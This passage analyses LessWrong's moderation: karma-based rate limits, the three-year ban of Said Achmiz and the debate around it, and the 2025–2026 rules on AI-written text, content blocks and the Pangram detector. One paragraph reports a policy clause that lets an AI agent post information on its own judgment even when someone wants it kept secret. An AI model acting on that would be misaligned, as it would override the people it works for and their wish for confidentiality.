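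Arnold answered that well-argued contrarian posts usually do very well on LessWrong, and that people who complain about downvotes have mostly argued badly or repeated old points. He also acknowledged that weak comments tend to gain a little karma if they support the consensus and lose a little if they oppose it. A karma threshold turns that small bias into a large difference in who may comment. Of two equally mediocre newcomers, one who gains a point per comment is free of limits after five comments, while one who loses a point per comment is limited to one comment a day right after their first.

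In 2024 someone asked whether the limits had improved any measure the team cared about. A moderator replied that the team had not written anything up, but their sense was that the effect had been "relatively minor", mostly because the limits were fairly lenient. Another moderator thought the automatic limits handled most cases well, without months of hesitation, but said the real test would be whether good writers enjoyed the site more and readers found the comments better.

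LessWrong could study the effects of its limits by comparing users just above and just below a karma threshold. Newcomers with totals of 0 and −1 are probably very similar, yet the first group can comment three times a day and the second only once. If the second group gives up much more often, and readers who cannot see the scores rate both groups' comments equally, the limit is driving away decent contributors over a point or two of karma.

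### Habryka's principles

By April 2024 the moderators were also setting stricter limits by hand again, and some users called these limits bans. Habryka replied at length about how he moderates. He said he pays little attention to whether someone is genuinely trying to contribute, and mostly judges their effect on discussion. He also defended limiting people whose comments do no active harm, arguing that mediocre comments lower the signal-to-noise ratio.

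Habryka thinks established users deserve an explanation and a chance to change his mind, while newcomers mostly do not. After spending many hundreds of hours giving people individual feedback, he concluded that it rarely helps, especially the second or third time. He made exceptions for young people and those still learning English.

Instead of fixed rules, Habryka prefers something like case law, in which past decisions guide later ones, because people go as close as they can to breaking any clear rule. The tips from bhauth are a good example, but they concern thresholds that Habryka's own team had published. Habryka's judgments are harder to game than Arnold's automatic limits, but also harder to predict. One user whose commenting was limited said that a complex model nobody can explain amounts to a gut feeling, and that moderators cannot use it to moderate well on subjects they do not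 understand.

Habryka said he tries to judge people's methods rather than their conclusions. He is comfortable limiting people who argue from authority, dislike speaking in probabilities or cannot hold several conflicting models in mind, but he sets a higher bar for limiting people who disagree with him. This is a reasonable safeguard when a person makes the decision. The automatic system lacks it, since a downvote for bad reasoning counts the same as a downvote for an unwelcome conclusion.

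He also preferred limits to bans. In his experience, limits escalated much less and were much easier to reverse. A limited user can still complain and take part in discussion of their own posts, and he wanted people to read a cap of one comment every three days as a request to comment mainly on their own posts. The distinction between a user's own posts and other people's matters little to newcomers under the automatic rules, because the default and negative-karma limits cover comments on both.

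The rate-limited user who objected to unexplained models also said that the team had never warned them. Habryka quoted messages from the previous year, in one of which the user was told that nearly 1,000 karma from nearly 900 comments was not a great sign. But that message ended with "the rate limit is your warning", so the user was right that the penalty came first.

### The case against Said Achmiz

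Rate limits did not solve Habryka's longest-running problem, the behaviour of Said Achmiz, who has commented on LessWrong since 2010 and helped build the alternative interface GreaterWrong. Moderators first warned Achmiz in about 2017. In 2023, after a long quarrel between Achmiz and Duncan Sabien, Arnold limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months. According to Habryka, Achmiz improved for a few months and then went back to the same behaviour. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka says he had spent around a hundred hours almost every year trying to change how Achmiz commented.

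The post describes two cultures that a forum can slide into. In what Habryka calls the sneer attractor, critics never quite state their complaint. Each reader fills in a different one, so the group appears to agree and nobody has to defend anything. In the LinkedIn attractor, people exchange praise because each benefits from having their reputation protected. This harms outsiders who need to know whom to trust. Habryka believed that Achmiz protected LessWrong from mutual praise but pushed it substantially towards sneering.

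Habryka's explanation is mainly about effort. His best guess is that answering a critical comment well enough to satisfy readers takes about five times as long as writing it. At that rate, ten questions that each take a critic ten minutes to write would take the author more than eight hours to answer. The critic can leave at any point without losing face, but the author usually feels obliged to reply. In a university seminar, someone who kept asking easily answered questions would lose standing, and the chair would ask them to interrupt less. Habryka thinks these checks fail online, where people come and go, tone is hard to read, and a few heavy voters can decide comment scores deep in a thread.

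Habryka also argued for heavier penalties when an offence is hard to catch. To deter someone, the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught must be greater than the gain from the offence. If rudeness is worth 10 points to the offender, the penalty must exceed 20 points when moderators catch it half the time, and 200 when it is veiled and they catch it only one time in twenty. He counted ambiguous aggression as hard to catch because the writer can always claim to have asked an innocent question.

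A commenter objected that offences that are hard to catch are also easy to see where they do not exist, and Habryka agreed that his argument had left out false positives. Including them changes the result considerably. Suppose moderators misread one honest question in fifty as an attack. If the penalty is 20 points, the expected penalty for asking an honest question is 0.4 points. If it is 200, the expected penalty is 4 points, enough to deter someone who gains one point from asking and would have asked under the smaller penalty.

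Habryka considered appointing a panel of independent judges but decided against it because he expected its members to have too little at stake to do the work well, and he wanted users to be able to argue with the person responsible. He decided the case himself and banned Achmiz for three years. The precedents he drew from it include that commenters are partly responsible for the implications many readers consistently see in their comments, and that users may not win arguments by outlasting everyone else.

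### Silence, and the duty to answer

In a 2020 comment that Habryka quotes, Achmiz wrote that authors must always answer simple requests for definitions or examples, and that an author who doesn't "should be interpreted as ignorant". Habryka replied that most of the site rejects this obligation. But few authors know that, so each new question from Achmiz still seems to require an answer.

Achmiz's friend Zack M. Davis gave the fullest defence of him in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* (May 2026), arguing that Habryka had misrepresented this view. Achmiz had clarified on the same day in 2020 that someone else could answer in the author's place, or the author could answer in later work. In 2023 he added that people should feel free to downvote and ignore comments they found unproductive, including his own. Habryka's post links to the first clarification in a footnote, but its main text gives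 a harsher version of Achmiz's position.

Davis also argued that silence is evidence, because authors who cannot answer are more likely to say nothing. He is right, but the evidence is often weak. If authors who could answer stay silent half the time and those who couldn't stay silent nine times in ten, one unanswered question multiplies the odds of ignorance by only 1.8. The more questions a critic asks, the more often even well-informed authors will skip some, and the weaker the evidence from each silence. Silence alone is too weak a reason for an author to be "interpreted as ignorant."

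### Davis's case for harsh critics

Davis starts from a complaint, quoted by Habryka, that commenters tear apart parts of a post the author did not consider important. He notices that the complaint includes no claim that the commenters are wrong. He argues that a forum can force people to fix their arguments only if someone points out their errors, including small ones. LessWrong's early essays told readers to imagine what a sceptic would say and to "try to think the thought that hurts the most". Davis thinks Achmiz did this work for authors for free.

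Davis also saw no problem with the five-to-one ratio, because checking is usually easier than creating, readers can downvote foolish questions, and thorough answers tend to earn more karma than the questions that prompted them. He doubted that the examples showed sneering. In one, Achmiz had quoted two seemingly conflicting passages from a post and added only "Hm." Achmiz explained the point when people asked, whereas sneerers, as Habryka describes them, refuse to say what bothers them. Habryka accused Achmiz of doing little intellectual work in the rest of that thread, but at the time he had called one of Achmiz's longer comments there "a great comment".

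Matthew Graves, who posts as Vaniver and sits on Lightcone's board, replied under Davis's post that the team still held the founding values but weighed them differently. He thought Davis and Achmiz gave no weight to the social downsides of criticism, while he and Habryka thought those downsides too large to ignore. His example was the Royal Society, the scientific academy founded in seventeenth-century England, which he said took manners seriously because it wanted members to keep attending and supplying data. Davis had supposed that it owed its success to experiment. A reader called this the most important point of disagreement and asked whether institutions known for intellectual progress generally have cultures of blunt criticism. Nobody in the discussion offered more than a few examples in reply.

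Davis was most effective when he checked the claim that Achmiz drove authors away. In June 2025 Habryka had named several such authors, including the bloggers Scott Alexander and Jacob Falkovich. Alexander told Davis that he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember any personal experience with him. Falkovich had written in 2018 that his impression had "flipped entirely to become positive". Habryka said he was recalling old conversations with both. However, Sabien had withheld a post because of Achmiz, and other authors have complained publicly. Habryka said he would have made the same decision without any complaints. Davis points out that if a commenter drives authors away, we should expect complaints, so their absence would be evidence against the claim.

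Davis suggested letting individual authors deal with Achmiz instead. Since 2018, authors with 50 karma have been able to ban commenters from posts on their personal blogs, and those with 2,000 karma can do the same on front-page posts. Eight users had banned Achmiz. Arnold had defended this power in 2023, arguing that authors need to enjoy the site and don't have to give someone they dislike access to their audience, since a banned critic can write a separate post. He was warier of bans on posts proposing new norms for the site, because they might silence the people with the most objections. Habryka likewise thought that everyone should be able to comment on any official version of the rules.

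Habryka answered that Achmiz undermined these bans by calling for social censure of authors who used them. Davis examined the comments and found reasonable ones, such as a note that Achmiz could no longer reply to a discussion he had joined. Either way, Davis's remedy has a gap, because an author with 500 karma cannot ban anyone from a front-page post, and newer authors are probably the easiest to scare off. Davis suggests in a footnote that the team could drop the karma requirements. That would have been worth trying before a three-year ban, though each author would still have had to encounter Achmiz before banning him.

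Davis also objected to how the team handled dissent after the ban. When a user asked in a post which top authors Achmiz had driven away, Habryka unlisted the post, although it had 48 karma, and moved the question to a comment under his own announcement. He said he had spent more than 60 hours on the announcement to avoid arguing the case repeatedly. Davis replied that a moderator's convenience is no reason to hide a discussion other people want to have. The decision is hard to reconcile with Habryka's statement in the announcement that users who disagreed could write a post about it, though Davis's own critique of about 18,000 words did appear on the site.

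Users' accounts of the ban's effects are mixed. One occasional user said that fear of Achmiz was perhaps an eighth of the reason they had drifted away, and thought they were now more likely to return. Another user predicted in July 2025 that a ban would reduce the site's value to them by about 5%. A year later they said its value had fallen, but they did not know how much of that was due to the ban. Wei Dai warned that discouraging low-effort criticism would reduce the amount of criticism without improving its quality.

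The team could test these claims by comparing authors who often received comments from Achmiz with similar authors who rarely did, before and after August 2025. If Habryka is right, the first group's posting should have increased relative to the second's. To test Davis's side, readers who don't know the dates could look for serious errors in posts from both periods and check how often a commenter had caught them. More posts with the same share of errors caught would favour Habryka, while the same number of posts with fewer errors caught would favour Davis. If both posts and uncaught errors increased, the team would have to decide how many mistakes it would accept in exchange for more writing.

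## Rules for text written by AI

One of Habryka's complaints about Achmiz was that a critic could write a question in far less time than an author needed to answer it. Large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, made this imbalance much worse. Anyone could produce a long essay in seconds and leave moderators to work out whether it contained any ideas. In 2025 a moderator estimated that LessWrong received four or five AI-written posts a day. At another point before the rules changed in 2026, a moderator linked to twelve from the previous twelve hours and said there had been more.

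### The 2025 policy

The team's first rules, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, date from 24 March 2025, according to a note by the essayist Gwern Branwen in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*. Authors could use AI as a writing or research assistant if they added significant value beyond what it produced and vouched for the result. They had to leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand, and avoid "the stereotypical writing style of an AI assistant". The team suggested spending at least one minute per 50 words. Authors could also put unedited output in a labelled, collapsible section if the post made sense without it. A note at the top of the page, apparently a later addition, bars first-time writers from using any AI text.

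The policy also had a section for AI agents, programs that can act on their own. An agent needed a human co-author to vouch for its posts unless it had information that was not widely known and had thought through its belief that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects. In that case, it could post alone, even if someone wanted the information kept secret. The team kept this section when it replaced the other rules in 2026.

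AI assistants write in a recognisable style by default, so the style clause excluded most of what they produced. The team later called it a "de-facto ban" that moderators had enforced mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones. In September 2025, a moderator publicly criticised the AI-edited prose of a lawyer's post about banning advanced AI, which was the second most upvoted post of its week. The lawyer replied that the AI had only edited the text, and asked about another established user who had also written a post with AI. The moderator worried that a popular post would set an example, and hadn't noticed any AI in the other user's post, which the moderator took as a sign that it was acceptable. An author who could hide the style was therefore less likely to face moderation than one who had used AI just as much but less skilfully.

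The lawyer asked for a more precise rule. Another user complained that non-native speakers need AI to check their grammar and then get blamed for sounding like AI. A moderator answered that a good reason for using AI doesn't make the text better, and that the team had no time to investigate people's reasons. A second non-native speaker rejected the complaint and suggested risking a few grammatical errors or asking a person to read the draft.

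### Content blocks and automatic rejection

By mid-March 2026 the team had published new rules in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, probably written by the developer Robert Mushkatblat. The rules introduced the LLM content block, a marked section of a post that attributes its text to a named AI model. Authors must use the block for text that an LLM wrote, even if a person edited it afterwards, and for text that a person wrote and an LLM then substantially revised. Human writing that an LLM only lightly edited can stay outside the block, as can code and anything the author wrote using facts or arguments that an LLM helped to find. Copying whole phrases from an LLM counts as using its text, but picking up a useful term doesn't.

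The announcement defined "substantially" only with a footnote: "We'll know it when we see it." Habryka explained in the comments that suggesting changes to a few scattered sentences is light editing, while rewriting several sentences in a row or adding paragraphs is heavy.

The team also began enforcing the rule on approved users, whose contributions go live without a moderator reviewing them first. Software now automatically rejects their posts, as it already did with newcomers' posts, if the text outside the blocks scores above a threshold for AI writing. The team said it would lower the threshold but didn't publish the number. The announcement doesn't name the detector either, though a comment about "our LLM detector" refers to a post's score on Pangram, a commercial service. Newcomers can use the blocks, but a first post of mostly AI text will probably still not meet the higher standard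 for new users.

One critic described the new rules as a blanket ban on substantial AI use, while a moderator called them almost strictly more permissive than the old ones. The moderator is right about openly AI-written text, which authors can now include in the body of a post. But the rules became stricter for established authors who had been publishing edited AI drafts unnoticed. The old rules, as written, allowed these drafts after enough editing, while the new ones require a label.

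Another user thought the problem was too small to justify the change, having counted about 12 manual rejections for AI writing over six months, compared with 507 accepted posts in February 2026 alone. But the user also noticed that software had made the vast majority of such rejections, so the manual count is a poor measure of how much AI text arrives. At a dozen AI-written posts a day, LessWrong would have received 336 that February, about two for every three posts it accepted.

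### The argument from testimony

The reasoning behind the 2026 rules draws heavily on Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025). Benson-Tilsen argued that readers care about the thinking behind a text as well as the words. When a person makes a claim, others can ask for their reasons, compare it with what they said before, and trust them less if it turns out to be false. Readers can also trace a claim to its source. If Bob and Carol both call Alice dishonest, but both are relying on Eve, there is only one witness. A person who posts an LLM's claims may have no reasons of their own to give when asked.

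Benson-Tilsen also doubted that such text was worth posting. If it contains a surprising claim that the author hasn't investigated, the author doesn't know whether the claim is true. An author who has investigated the claim can write something more interesting in their own words. If nothing in the text is surprising, there is little reason to publish it.

In the announcement, the team objects to AI text because someone other than the author produced it, which would also count against a human ghostwriter. This argument doesn't depend on one of Benson-Tilsen's premises, that LLMs in 2025 had no mind behind their words. If a reader asks why the author is so confident about a claim, the author should not have to admit that they didn't write the sentence and, on rereading it, don't believe it that strongly.

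Heavy editing creates this problem because an LLM asked to polish a paragraph often adds qualifiers or replaces words, and its smooth prose makes the changes easy to miss. Suppose an author has tried a method twice and wants to write: "I was surprised that it worked, so it might be worth a proper test." Four ways of using an LLM lead to different results under the rules:

| Kind of help | What the LLM does | Where the text goes |
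|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Turns a recording of the sentence into text and removes the "ums" | Main text |
| Research | Finds two earlier studies, which the author reads and describes in their own words | Main text |
| Light editing | Fixes a typo and suggests moving the sentence to the introduction | Main text |
| Heavy editing | Rewrites the whole paragraph, which now says that the tests "demonstrate a robust effect" | LLM content block |

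In the first three cases, the author can still explain what they tried and how sure they are. In the last, a reader who asks about the robust effect will learn that the author never believed in one. The amount of rewriting is only a rough guide to whether the author can still explain the claims, because an LLM could rephrase a whole page without changing any of them, or change one by replacing "might" with "will".

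In his own comments, Habryka puts more weight on personal experience. Neel Nanda, who studies how AI models work internally, had suggested that authors tag each post on a scale of how much an LLM contributed. Habryka replied that labelling a post "50% AI written" would do almost nothing to preserve testimony. Posts on LessWrong often include remarks such as "I was surprised by X", and if an LLM made up some of those experiences, readers of a half-AI post cannot tell which ones are real. He thought editing usually could not fix this. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about LLMs, follows a similar rule on his blog. He lets LLMs proofread, but he himself writes anything that expresses an opinion or uses the word "I".

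In an earlier exchange, a moderator who was evidently Habryka (the other user addressed him as "sovereign ruler of lesswrong") gave a more practical reason. He was very confident that allowing unmarked AI text would either make the platform collapse quickly or force drastic changes to voting. He also disputed that an LLM merely makes an author's facts read smoothly, arguing that the qualifiers and logical connections it adds are often more informative than the facts.

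Testimony matters less when readers can check a claim for themselves. One commenter gave the example of an LLM that writes a proof a computer can verify and then explains it in English, in which case nobody would need to know what the author believed. Testimony also does not make a claim correct. LessWrong's moderators featured a post on solar storms whose author had used an LLM for research. A reader later showed the post to an expert and reported that its plasma physics was "mostly wrong". A moderator tentatively agreed that it had more errors than they would have wanted, but thought its main thesis held up and that blaming the LLM research was a mistake.

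Some readers were therefore more concerned about AI research than AI prose, and one proposed flagging any fact that came from an LLM and hadn't been independently verified. Another replied that people could always do bad research with a search engine. That is a fair defence of the exemption, but the exemption means that the rule protects readers from authors who don't believe what they write and does little about authors who sincerely believe an LLM's mistakes.

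### Labels that authors feared and readers missed

Nanda often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. He read the new rules as requiring him to label four popular posts as AI output. He expected readers to take the label as a sign of worthless text, and said he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere. Moderators told him that all four posts were fine, and one added that they scored 0.0 on the detector. Habryka said he hadn't been thinking of transcription when he considered the policy, and that a lightly edited transcript did not require a block.

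This reassured Nanda, but he pointed out that the published wording still seemed to cover his posts. A critic later suspected that there was one rule for Nanda, whose work had earned trust, and another for everyone else. The moderators' explanation applied to any author who dictates a full draft, but they had looked at Nanda's finished posts before answering, and a newcomer who describes the same methods is unlikely to get the same attention.

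The blocks are harder to use for authors who write by going back and forth with an LLM. One reader said that good writing of this kind almost never separates into human and AI parts, and another said they had nearly always found the posts Jan Kulveit writes this way valuable. A moderator agreed that the blocks don't fit such work well, but worried that more categories would confuse everyone. For now, authors can label a block "LLM+Human". The team was also considering letting them show the prompt and how much a person had edited the output.

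Many readers couldn't tell the blocks from the surrounding text. Each block begins with a small line naming the model and ends with a small closing mark, but the text between them differs only in its sans-serif font. One reader thought that only the first paragraph of the announcement's own block was AI-written. Another nearly complained that the announcement broke the rule it was introducing. Jim Babcock, who had joked that Habryka must have "serif-synaesthesia", added a game to the announcement that tests whether people can tell the fonts apart. Gwern had tried a similar pair of fonts on his website to mark editors' insertions, but even he often failed to notice the change, so he switched to a typewriter-style font.

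Habryka made the blocks subtle on purpose. He wanted curious readers to be able to find out who wrote a passage, which he thought they could do within five seconds, but he didn't want to remind them constantly. He compared the blocks to long parentheses, arguing that people can find where one opens and closes even though nothing marks the middle. He also feared that a large, obtrusive box would discourage authors from using the blocks, or from using AI at all. When a critic called the negative feedback nearly unanimous, someone replied that people who have no trouble with a design rarely comment on it.

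That reply is a good reason not to count complaints, but a reader who doesn't suspect that a passage is AI-written still has no reason to look for the markers, and will take "I was surprised" as the author's own experience. Habryka's concern about authors avoiding the blocks also depends on how easily they can do so undetected. If the detector is reliable, an author who hides AI text will have the post rejected, and the team can use a more visible label. Some authors might then leave, as Nanda said he might, but fewer could stay and hide their AI text.

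### Rival rules

Several users wanted the site to judge text by its quality alone. One asked why the site shouldn't publish an AI-written post that passes every check, with the model named as its author. Someone replied that people who cannot write well usually cannot recognise good writing either, so the AI posts they choose to submit are much worse than the average human post. Even if the quality were equal, readers can get AI text whenever they want, with prompts that suit them, while human writing is scarcer. Others trusted votes to sort good posts from bad, but karma only works after people have spent time reading, and Raymond Arnold said he had seen obvious AI filler reach about 20 karma.

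Arnold had argued in 2025 that AI text would be worth admitting only if it matched at least the better half of LessWrong's content, and maybe the best quarter. The site already let in weak human posts because checking them all took too much work, and LLMs could produce many more of them. This argument weakens as models improve, and the moderator, evidently Habryka, expected that "something big" would have to change within a year or two. The testimony argument doesn't weaken in the same way, because an essay written by someone else, however good, is still not the author's account of what they think.

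Gwern proposed that people must improve any AI text before posting it, unless they present it as a sample of AI writing. They should check that its references exist and support its claims, and fix any errors. Gwern thought writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it, and wanted moderators to treat violations as spam. His proposal is close to the 2025 policy, as he noted, and is more welcoming to careful authors than the 2026 rules. But moderators can't see how much work went into a text, so they tend to judge it by its style.

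The Effective Altruism Forum chose disclosure of AI use and mostly let readers decide what to make of it. Its moderators discouraged AI text but did not ban it, and they made low-quality posts less visible. *EA Forum LLM-use policy* recommends using an LLM to turn a spoken "mind-dump" into bullet points and then an essay, if the result is good. At first authors had to write their own disclosures. Some who had used AI only for research, or not at all, added unnecessary ones, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it substantially. On 3 July 2026 the Forum started using Pangram to label posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, with no label for low scores. The moderators chose broad bands in case the scores were inaccurate, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text would get no label. Authors can see their label while drafting and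 dispute it.

These labels have the weakness Habryka described in the percentage he rejected, because a reader of a "partly AI-written" post still doesn't know which parts AI wrote. But they do tell readers before they start, which LessWrong's faint blocks may not. Substack, a newsletter platform, also gives readers the choice by letting them scan posts with the same detector, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future*. *Policy for LLM (AI) Use*, from the software project web-platform-tests, is closer to LessWrong's rules. Contributors may use LLMs to write code, but in discussions they must label AI text and put it in a collapsible section.

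Arnold thought LessWrong's 2026 rules were too friendly to AI writing. He believed that more than 75% of users who made LLMs a significant part of their writing process would be making a mistake, and would have trusted mainly people who had written, or obviously could write, several posts with over 100 karma. He worried less about false "I" statements than about AI text weakening an author's promise that each published sentence is interesting and worth adding to the conversation. He wanted the blocks of AI text to look like quotations, so that someone skimming wouldn't mistake them for the main text. He had no objection to methods like Nanda's, which begin and end with a lot of human work.

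### What authors and detectors get wrong

Nanda had offered to declare that he stood by a post as much as if he had written every word. One moderator said this was roughly the standard they wanted, but they had been surprised by how badly people judged whether their own posts met it. High-karma users made this mistake less often than newcomers, but still too often. Authors could ask a moderator to check a heavily edited post before publication and, if the moderator agreed, leave out the blocks. The Forum's experience with misleading disclosures is another reason not to rely on authors' word, although some of those authors may have been dishonest rather than mistaken.

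One user in the LessWrong discussion dictated two-thirds of a long series, had Claude clean up the transcripts, and noticed nothing wrong. Later they found the text "basically useless" and rewrote nearly every sentence by hand. They mostly blamed their dictation, which had left out explanations that other readers needed. Their case shows that an author can badly misjudge a cleaned-up draft, but it doesn't show that Claude attributed beliefs to them that they didn't hold. A more direct test would be to have an LLM heavily edit authors' drafts, wait a week, and ask each author which sentences they would defend, mixing in some from their original draft. If authors rejected edited and original sentences equally often, Nanda's declaration would be good enough.

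Estimates of the detector's error rate vary widely. Pangram says it wrongly flags one human text in 10,000, compared with 1–5% for its competitors, according to TBPN Digest's *Pangram Labs' AI slop detector goes viral* (2026). A newcomer to LessWrong wrote that independent studies of detectors often find rates above 10%, and that two other tools had given three of the newcomer's own papers AI scores of 55–70%. If LessWrong receives about 500 human-written posts a month, Pangram's rate would cause one wrongful rejection every 20 months, a 1% rate would cause five a month, and a 10% rate about fifty a month.

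Another critic cited a study in which the detector GPTZero gave human essays an average 14.75% chance of being AI-written. That average doesn't show how many of the essays would fail a high threshold, and GPTZero is a different product from Pangram. But Pangram's own figure may not apply to LessWrong either, since the team chose its own threshold and then lowered it. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also produces more false alarms.

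The detector can also miss AI text. Nanda said the LLM had helped substantially with his four posts, yet the detector scored them 0.0. Either his editing had restored his own voice or the detector failed to recognise the LLM's. In 2025 a moderator found AI submissions much harder to spot than a month or two earlier, and expected that human judgment would soon fail.

LessWrong could measure false alarms fairly easily, because it has thousands of posts from before 2019, when no LLM could write a passable essay. Running Pangram's detector on them at the current threshold would show how often it rejects human writing in the site's style. The result might understate the current rate of false alarms if Pangram trained on those posts, or if people have since started to write more like chatbots.
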